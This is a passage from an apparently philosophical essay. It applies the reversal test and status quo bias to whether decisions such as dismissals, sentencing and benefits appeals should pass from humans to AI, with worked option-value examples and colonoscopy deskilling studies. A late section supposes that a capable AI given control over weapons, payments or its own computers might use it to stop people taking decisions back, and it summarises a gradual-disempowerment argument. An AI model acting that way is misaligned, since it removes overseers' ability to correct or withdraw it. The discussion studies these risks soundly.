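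The losses and gains would also fall on different people. The agency's caseworkers would lose their jobs, while the gains would go to claimants who don't yet know that they will appeal. Only the caseworkers are organised, so a government will probably hear more about the losses. This is a reason to compensate the caseworkers, or to hand over each post when its holder retires. Either would reduce the losses without keeping the decisions human indefinitely.

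### A known record against an untried rival

Even if the genie removed every cost, a cautious person might still prefer managers because she knows what managers do. Tribunals have heard thousands of complaints about them, and unions know how to argue with them. Participants in the admissions experiment may have reasoned the same way when they trusted a method that colleges had used for ten years.

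In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen goes further and questions whether we should try to negate status quo bias at all. Janhonen argues that our inborn inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value, whether or not we can give reasons for them. If so, someone's inability to explain her preference for the present arrangement doesn't show that the preference is wrong.

Bostrom and Ord's discussion of evolution suggests when it makes sense to leave a decision with whoever already makes it. They accept that a human trait is probably near its best value if it plays the same role now as it did in the Stone Age, its costs and benefits haven't changed, evolution had time to optimise it, and what helped people reproduce also makes their lives go well. A sweet tooth doesn't meet these conditions because sugar is no longer scarce. Human courts do poorly on similar conditions. They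 have outlasted trial by ordeal and the personal justice of kings, but those were also human arrangements, so the courts' survival shows little about how judges compare with software. Institutions can also survive because they suit powerful people, just as evolution can favour a trait that makes the people who have it miserable.

A record is still evidence, and people who imagine software as the incumbent usually give it a record that today's software lacks. Comparing four worlds separates the record from the incumbency:

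| Who decides now | Has the software proved itself? | Someone who goes by the record | Someone who favours the incumbent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | No | Keeps humans | Keeps humans |
| Humans | Yes | Hands over | Keeps humans |
| Software | No | Takes the decision back | Keeps the software |
| Software | Yes | Keeps the software | Keeps the software |

People normally imagine the first and last rows, where both kinds of person give the same answers. The middle rows distinguish them. For the third row, suppose a firm discovers that a contractor switched dismissals to software last month and that nobody has ever checked its decisions. Most people would presumably want managers back at once, but they may only distrust an unchecked system rather than value human judgement for its own sake. For the second row, suppose the software has advised on every dismissal for years without anyone acting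 on its advice, and its advice has proved better than the managers' decisions. A person who objected that the software had no record can no longer give that reason. If she still wants managers to decide, she needs a reason based on dignity or accountability to answer the charge of bias.

Software's lack of a track record is a weaker reason to leave decisions with managers when a trial could provide that record. Suppose managers' decisions score 80 for certain, while the software would score 100 or 50 with equal chances. The software would average 75, so a firm that had to choose today should keep its managers. This agrees with Bostrom and Ord, who say that uncertainty favours the present arrangement only when the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains. But a firm that tries the software first, and adopts it only if it turns out to be good, gets 100 half the time and 80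 the other half, which averages 90. Uncertainty about the software therefore supports running a trial rather than forbidding one.

Trial runs can't always settle the question. A court could record what sentence an AI system would have given in every case, but nobody could score those sentences without agreeing on what punishment is for. Military exercises could show how a system responds to simulated warnings of a nuclear attack, but not how it would respond to a real warning of a kind its designers hadn't imagined. The possible losses from a nuclear mistake are also so large that a modest chance of failure could outweigh many small improvements.

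Caution about the unknown also doesn't fully explain how people behave. In a working paper, *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias*, Romagnoli (2015) reports an experiment with ambiguous options, meaning options whose odds people don't know. Participants showed no bias towards the existing option when both options were ambiguous or both were clear. They favoured a clear existing option over an ambiguous alternative, which is cautious, but they also favoured an ambiguous existing option over a clear alternative, which is the opposite. The paper suggests that people may stay put when the options are very different from each other. This is one experiment, but human and software decision-makers are very different, so someone who says she merely wants the better-known option should check that she would also want it if it were the new one.

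### What a failed test proves

Steve Clarke argues that the reversal test needs a better description, including a clearer account of the burden of proof it places on people. The original wording gives him some support. In the formal statement, someone who can't justify the present value gives us "reason to suspect" status quo bias. Seven pages later, Bostrom and Ord infer that if people's considered judgements change after the test, their earlier judgements "were in fact affected" by it. This second claim is much stronger, and it doesn't hold for the swapped-incumbent version, because a person may change her mind about software after the question leads her to picture twenty good years of it.

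Clarke remarks that Nebel has redescribed the test as a test for *irrational* status quo bias. This seems an improvement for questions about who decides, because a person can then admit that she leans towards whoever already decides, and the argument can move on to whether she has a good reason to.

On another point, Clarke defends Bostrom and Ord against Nordmann, who had likened them to creationists demanding equal standing with biologists. Clarke answers that creationists are trying to escape a burden of proof that science places on them, whereas the reversal test places a burden on someone else. He adds that opponents of cognitive enhancement don't seem to have evidence comparable to the evidence for evolution. Supporters of human decision-makers can draw on centuries of experience with human judges, but hardly any with the alternative.

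Clarke disagrees with Bostrom and Ord about an imagined tribe of *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, that debates whether to raise its intelligence to our level. Bostrom and Ord think uncertainty about the results was a reason for the tribe to go ahead, since its members could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Clarke accepts that the cleverer tribe would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think that it would be happier, since people in simple pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. He finds the reply that biases would make the tribe undervalue the gains speculative, because human thinking has many biases and they pull in different directions.

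This affects how much weight to give people's contentment with the system they grew up under. We value literature partly because enhancement made us the kind of creature that does. Similarly, citizens who had lived with automated dismissals for twenty years might praise the system's speed and consistency because they had come to expect those things from an employer. Their approval would be some evidence in favor of the change, but it wouldn't be neutral.

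Clarke also rejects the hope that people could become morally better as well as cleverer, which would keep their selfishness from making the added intelligence dangerous. Software might similarly make employers better at getting what they want without improving their aims. This can be a good objection to handing decisions to software, but it would be equally good if software already made them, so it doesn't help a supporter who says that her answer would then change.

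His remaining complaint is that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than its inventors thought. As of 2016, he knew of no philosopher who had applied the double reversal test in a published article or book. Bostrom and Ord allow that their tests may seem to change fewer minds about economic policy than about altering human beings, and guess that people are less biased about familiar subjects. Deciding who may dismiss workers or refuse loans is closer to economic policy than to gene therapy. A critic should therefore expect more supporters of the current arrangement to have real reasons, and fewer to be simply attached to what they know.

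### Existing things of value

A third defence applies even if the replacement would be better, would cost nothing to install and has a proven record. In *Rescuing Conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (not the Harvard law professor I. Glenn Cohen) argues that we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with things of equal or greater value. Nebel applies this principle to customs and institutions as well as objects. Someone who would swap Oxford for a slightly better university cares about the value and not about Oxford. Similarly, it would be strange to tell the biblical Job that he had lost nothing because God gave him ten more children after letting Satan kill his first ones.

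The principle changes the graph behind the reversal test. Suppose a small step up would improve matters by 2 points and a small step down would worsen them by 2, but either step would damage an existing way of life worth 3 points. Going up then loses 1 point and going down loses 5, so staying put is better than either. The damage creates a small peak wherever a society happens to be, so it is no longer a coincidence that people find themselves on one. A step up that improved matters by 10 points would still be worth taking, which is why Nebel calls the rescue from the reversal test partial.

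G. A. Cohen thought that the test didn't apply to him, because Bostrom and Ord limited it to beliefs about consequences and his principle concerns how to treat valuable things. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, were not convinced. Nebel shares their suspicion that the principle favours the status quo, but thinks favouring it can be rational. He denies that G. A. Cohen can keep consequences out of it, because acting rightly may itself make an outcome better. A person could save two drowning strangers only by taking a lifebuoy from her mother, who would then drown. If she leaves her mother the lifebuoy, Nebel thinks, the world may be better overall despite the extra death, because she has acted rightly. In the same way, keeping an old and valued court may make a country better in one respect.

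The principle protects only what is valuable, so it doesn't cover many of the decisions that people want to reserve for humans. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its classic drink with one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers rebelled because the old one was gone. Nebel doubts that his argument supports them, since the old drink was only a means to pleasure, though some might call it part of their culture. Few people would miss having managers tell workers that they are fired, and no sensible person values a president's power to launch nuclear weapons for its own sake. Jury trial is a much better candidate for protection, because many citizens value it apart from its verdicts.

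The principle gives even a jury only limited protection, because Nebel believes that injustice and harm usually matter more than preserving things of value. If replacing the jury with an AI system would spare 70 innocent people a year from prison, those people are existing things of value too, and a conservative has as much reason to protect their lives from ruin as to protect the jury. If it would spare one person in ten years, preserving the jury could plausibly matter more. The cases in between are harder, and the principle provides no way to weigh them. It also doesn't settle whether the loss of an old practice counts once, when the practice ends, or again in every year that people live without it.

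Conservatism of this kind can also favour new technology. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu conclude that it does not justify a sweeping objection to enhancement and may support enhancements that preserve valuable human features. Danaher's *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement* argues that enhancement may be essential for keeping our present values. For courts, this might mean giving judges software that finds errors in the evidence, so that human sentencing becomes good enough to keep.

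*Bioconservatism, partiality, and the human nature objection to enhancement* finds that the principle is not enough to fully revive the case against enhancement, and adds that we may reasonably be partial to humanity, much as parents may favour their own children. But this partiality would also be a reason to want human judges wherever AI systems already sat in court, so someone who relies on it can't say that her answer would change in those courts.

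### Protecting an AI incumbent, and bad institutions

All these defences would also protect AI decision-makers once they were in place. Two neighbouring countries with the same laws, crimes and software might have different courts, human in one and automated in the other, only because of an old election result. A defender of incumbents can tell both countries to keep the courts they have. She isn't contradicting herself, since, as Nebel points out, a preference can change with a person's starting point without being inconsistent at any one time. But she owes an explanation to a prisoner who would have gone free across the border, and "we have always done it this way" is a poor one if one country's courts are much more accurate than the other's.

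The defences would also have protected bad institutions. Until 1871, officers in the British infantry and cavalry could buy their ranks. Wealth is an absurd way to choose who commands soldiers, but the army had beaten Napoleon under this system, some officers were proud of the tradition, and abolishing it meant paying officers millions of pounds in compensation. Parliament paid the compensation. The alternative had already been tried in the artillery and engineers, which didn't sell commissions.

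Nebel can answer part of this objection, because he excludes injustice and harm from what deserves preserving. He adds that people's adjustment to an arrangement doesn't make it valuable. A wife whose husband dominates her may come to prefer her situation, but that doesn't make domination good for her. By the same reasoning, neither citizens' contentment with automated courts nor ours with human ones would be enough to make the courts worth protecting. Someone has to show that the practice is good. But defenders of bad institutions usually thought those institutions were good, and their attachment made it hard for them to see otherwise, which is the situation Bostrom and Ord designed their test for.

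The defences also last for different lengths of time. Switching costs could justify keeping human managers for a few years while a firm trains staff and earlier investments wear out. A missing track record justifies keeping humans in charge until a fair test produces one, which might take a year or two for loan applications and longer for dismissals. For the launch of nuclear weapons, there may never be such a record, so this defence could last as long as the weapons do. Conservatism about value can support juries, and perhaps a few other old and respected practices, while AI systems are only slightly better. If their lead keeps growing, that support weakens.

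A legislature that relied on cost or missing evidence would therefore have reason to limit how long its law lasts, for example with a review date or a standard of accuracy that would trigger a new vote. Neither the California bill on dismissals nor Article 22 sets a standard of accuracy. Their supporters may expect later legislators to amend them, or may have had a more permanent reason from the start.

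## Is handing decisions to AI as easy to undo as handing them back?

A review date in a law is useful only if the legislature can still act on it when it arrives. A country that keeps its human courts can hand cases to an AI system later, but one that hands them over now may have nobody left who can run a trial by the time of the review. The swapped-incumbent question misses this difference because it treats a handover and a handback as equivalent. If a handover is harder to undo, people can reasonably demand more evidence before making one, because they could lose the chance to correct a mistake. This reason is separate from the one-off cost of switching.

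### What the chance to change course is worth

Option value is economists' term for the value of being able to change course later. An invented example shows how large it can be. A government is deciding whether to let an AI system hear benefits appeals for the next ten years. The system has a 90 percent chance of being sound, which would make its decisions 2 units a year better than those of human caseworkers, and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden fault, which would make them 25 units a year worse. Nobody can tell which in advance, but a fault would show after one year.

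If the government can hand the appeals back to caseworkers at that point, a sound system produces a gain of 20 units and an unsound one a loss of 25. Weighted by their chances, these are a gain of 18 and a loss of 2.5, for an expected total of +15.5. If the government cannot hand them back, an unsound system does damage for all ten years, for a loss of 250 units. The weighted loss is then 25, and the expected total is −7. The system and the odds are the same in both cases, so being able to go back is worth the difference, 22.5 units.

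More generally, if an unsound system stays in charge for *t* years, the expected total is 18 − 2.5*t*.

| How long an unsound system stays in charge | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| 1 year | +15.5 |
| 3 years | +10.5 |
| 5 years | +5.5 |
| 8 years | −2 |
| All 10 years | −7 |
| No handover at all | 0 |

With these numbers, the government can expect to gain from the handover as long as it would take decisions back from an unsound system within a little over seven years. Even if handback after one year had only an even chance of working, the expected total would be +4.25, and the handover would be worthwhile as long as that chance was better than about one in three.

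The benefit of the handover also depends on the government learning in the first year whether the system is sound, and keeping it for the other nine years only if it is. The expected result in the first year is a loss of 0.7 units, so a government that looked only one year ahead would refuse the system even if handback were easy.

### Would people still know how to decide?

Handing decisions back requires people who can still do the job, and some evidence from colonoscopy suggests that skills fade quickly once AI helps with a task. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced software at the end of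 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The clinics were in a trial in which the software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic, when doctors were still getting used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged over 27 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients when working without it afterwards. The fall had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

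That is a large loss in three months for such experienced doctors. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, asks whether they had lost a skill or just changed their habits. He also notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with the software, so tiredness or haste might explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the suspension of Poland's bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists.

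Some of the study's other results also leave room for doubt about whether doctors lost skill. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Lost skill might lower detection rates both with and without the software, but so might a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, was almost exactly the same before and after. The biggest falls came at the clinics that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

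The journal later printed several letters about the study. In one, which shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to the rest. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let doctors lose the skills they need when the software fails or misleads them. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their own work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, identified direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

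A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, and finally without it again. They recorded how often each doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across. The rates in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent for the six experienced doctors, and 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent for the seven less experienced ones. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' last rate was not significantly different from their first. Six of the 13 doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two did about the same.

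Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. If that is right, skill returns after decisions are handed back, and a short delay would do little harm in the example above. But some of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

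Both studies tested something much milder than a handover, since the software pointed out suspicious spots while doctors still steered the camera and decided what to remove. If software decided every dismissal, managers would get no practice, and after twenty years most of the managers who had ever dismissed anyone would have retired. Skills could decline even before a handover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might lose influence to AI without a sudden takeover, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect firms and workers to invest less in training for tasks they think machines will soon do.

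Judgement may also need practice, but it's harder to measure than the ability to spot growths. In *The hidden risk of letting AI decide* (The Decoder, 2024), a psychologist who studies decision-making argues that good decisions take the self-discipline to work out what you need to know, compare several options, and avoid settling on one too early. The psychologist worries that people who receive ready-made answers will stop doing these things. The essay offers no data, but a manager's decision about whom to dismiss is more like the decisions it describes than like spotting growths in a colonoscopy.

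### Would anyone notice the fault?

In the example, people discover after a year that the system is unsound. Real faults may take longer to find, because people usually judge a system by comparing it with something else, often a human doing the same job. The Polish researchers could measure how well doctors worked without the software only because it was repeatedly switched off during the trial.

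A comparison with people who are out of practice also overstates the software's benefit. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of patients before the software was introduced. A few months later, they found them in 25.3 percent of patients with the software and 22.4 percent without it. The later figures alone would make the software appear to add almost three percentage points, even though the doctors had done better unaided before. Budzyń and colleagues think that randomised trials of such software may have exaggerated its benefits in this way.

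The same problem affects the critics' premise that an AI system would decide better than humans. If AI had heard every criminal case for twenty years, a test of human judges would measure people who had never tried a case. People might not ask for human judges back because they were content, or because they had no competent human courts to compare with their own.

People who see an error may still not act on it. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules the software will have to defend her decision. Agreeing with the software may feel safer. He adds that a biased system could make its mistakes "at a massive scale" if nobody supervised it, whereas a doctor's bad habits harm only her own patients.

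In Skeptic's *Can We Trust AI to Make Decisions?* (2024), Urs Gasser and Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, who study the governance of technology, argue that the more decisions machines make, the more the records they learn from will consist of their own choices. With less variety to learn from, the machines will keep refining what they already do and overlook alternatives. For example, a machine comparing early steam engines with horses would have rejected the engines because they wasted so much energy.

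If a bank's software refuses everyone who has recently changed jobs, the bank will never find out how many of them would have repaid. It could find out by lending to a few of them at random and accepting some bad loans. Gasser and Mayer-Schönberger doubt that society would often tolerate deliberately worse choices of this kind. They may be too pessimistic, since patients already agree to join trials in which chance decides their treatment. Human decision-makers can have the same problem. A judge who always refuses bail to a certain kind of defendant never learns how such defendants would have behaved if released.

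### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

People who can see the fault and still know how to decide must also have the power to insist on a handback. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they may gradually lose it, even if no AI system ever tries to seize control. Their argument about states goes roughly like this:

1. States serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers.
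2. As AI systems take over more work, states will get more of their revenue from AI profits and will need fewer people to run offices, police streets and fight wars.
3. A state that needs its citizens less has weaker reasons to listen to them, even if it goes on holding elections.
4. The economy and culture will also come to depend less on people, which makes it harder to use any one of them to correct the others.
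5. People could therefore lose their influence over these institutions in a way that is "effectively irreversible".

As evidence for the third step, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and can act more independently of their populations. They also point out that governments today can't treat the people they recruit soldiers and police from too badly, because those forces might refuse orders or let the government fall. The oil states are suggestive, but they don't show the outcome is inevitable. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is firmly democratic, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Established institutions may protect people for some time after the state stops needing them.

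Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the argument for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, it describes a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He argues that people usually interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, so the process could take a different path or reverse. The English exam grades and Australia's Robodebt scheme fit his view, because governments abandoned both systems after people objected.

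But those governments still needed their voters and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a time when governments won't, and no past case can test that. The two sides also disagree less than it seems. Jedlička includes lock-in among the social processes he expects to matter, so he accepts that some steps may be hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, although they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

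If this argument is right, it supports reserving some decisions for humans much more than others. A rule that a manager must approve every dismissal would not make the state depend on its citizens. A government could keep all its judges human while collecting nearly all its taxes from AI companies. Elections, courts that can rule against the government, and soldiers and police who can refuse an unlawful order are more important because people may need them to take back any other decision.

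Kulveit and colleagues include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions among their proposals, but expect such limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that keep the rule may also fall behind countries that don't, which could leave the strongest economies where people have the least influence. This gives a country some reason to seek agreements with others as well as pass its own law.

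### Power that nobody can withdraw

A government could also give an AI system the means to stop people from taking decisions back, such as control over weapons, payments or the computers it runs on. Unlike software for benefits appeals, a more capable system that pursued its own goals might use those means, because losing its power to decide would make its goals harder to reach.

Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) reports that the guiding document for Anthropic's Claude models now requires them not to "kill or disempower" humanity, where earlier versions set softer guidelines. The rule concerns how the models behave, and Anthropic has to train them to follow it. It doesn't stop a parliament from voting to give a system powers that no later parliament could take back. The statement by Biden and Xi does cover which decisions governments may hand to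 AI, but only for nuclear weapons.

People might have good reasons to give an AI authority that they cannot take back. Two hostile countries could ask a neutral AI system to monitor a treaty, and each might trust it only if the other could not switch it off after an unwelcome ruling. Governments make central banks independent for a similar reason, though a legislature can normally change the law if the arrangement fails badly enough.

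If the government could never take the decisions back, a hidden fault would do damage for all ten years of the example, so the government should accept the system only if the chance of a fault were below about 7 percent. If it could take them back after one year, it could accept a chance of up to about 44 percent.

### Waiting can do permanent harm too

Critics of reserved decisions can reply that human mistakes are just as permanent. An innocent man can't get back ten years in prison, whether a person or an AI sent him there. If the AI system in the example is sound, every year of delay permanently loses 2 units. The permanence of harm is therefore no general reason to prefer human decisions. A possible reason is that human control might be easier to undo than AI control, since a country with bad human judges can appoint better ones or replace them with software. Human rule can also be hard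 to escape, as it is under a dictator, but dictators eventually die, and until then they need people who will obey them.

Bostrom and Ord count uncertainty in favour of the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains, so uncertainty alone doesn't settle the matter either. In the example, the expected gain is 18 units whether or not handback works, while the expected loss is 2.5 units if it works and 25 if it is impossible. Under their rule, the government should go ahead if handback works and refuse if it is impossible. The rule also covers option value, because an accurate estimate of the losses already includes it.

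Bostrom and Ord accept that some aversion to risk may be appropriate. But just as they count the disasters that cleverer people might prevent, a fair estimate of the risk of handing decisions to AI has to include the risks that a good AI system would reduce.

A mistaken handover of decisions to AI may be harder to correct than a mistaken cognitive enhancement. People who had become cleverer would still run their own affairs and would probably be better at noticing if the change had been an error, while people who had handed over decisions may become worse at noticing errors and less able to act on them. Someone could therefore accept Bostrom and Ord's case for enhancement and still want stronger evidence before a handover.

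### Handing over in stages

A government can reduce these risks by moving gradually. Suppose it first ran the AI system for a year without acting on its decisions, and this trial would reveal any fault. The government could then adopt the system only if it was sound, and expect 16.2 units from the remaining nine years. That is slightly better than an immediate handover that is easy to undo, and it works even if the handover can't be undone. Where a trial can't reproduce real conditions, the government could start by giving the system a tenth of the appeals. This would cut the expected loss in the first year from 0.7 units to 0.07, though a fault might take longer to notice with fewer cases.

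The government could also keep some people in practice permanently. For hospitals, van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. A similar arrangement for benefits appeals might leave a tenth of them with caseworkers. If that kept the caseworkers able to take back the rest after a year, the expected total would be about 14 units. The government would give up 1.5 of the 15.5 units to protect itself against the outcome of −7.

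If the system were sound, people whose appeals went to humans would get slightly worse decisions so that caseworkers stayed in practice. In criminal courts, some innocent defendants might go to prison to keep judges in practice, which would be very hard to justify to them. Judges could instead practise on simulated trials, or decide the same cases as the system without their verdicts taking effect. They might take less care over verdicts that affected nobody, but their practice would not harm defendants.

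A staged handover can also go further than anyone intended. An agency that has automated nine-tenths of its appeals will come under pressure to automate the rest, especially if other agencies already have. It would help to decide at the start, before the savings give officials more reason to be lenient, what error rate would halt the process and how many trained caseworkers must remain.

These precautions don't justify reserving decisions for humans permanently. In the example, a government that never hands over the appeals gets nothing, which is worse than any handover it can reverse within seven years. Keeping humans in charge has option value partly because the government can still hand over later, and it loses that part if it resolves never to do so. If trained people, independent checks and a working off switch make handback reliable, a supporter who still wants humans to decide needs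 another reason, such as the value of self-government.

Being able to correct a mistake helps very little where a single fault could be catastrophic. A system that launched nuclear weapons by mistake would do its worst damage before anyone could take the decision back. A human could make the same mistake, so even there the argument depends on whether the system or the human is more likely to make it.

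Someone who cares about reversibility can also answer consistently when the roles are swapped and an AI system already decides every benefits appeal. She would ask for enough trained caseworkers to take over, regular comparisons between their decisions and the system's, and a legal power to switch the system off. She might be content to let it keep deciding most appeals.
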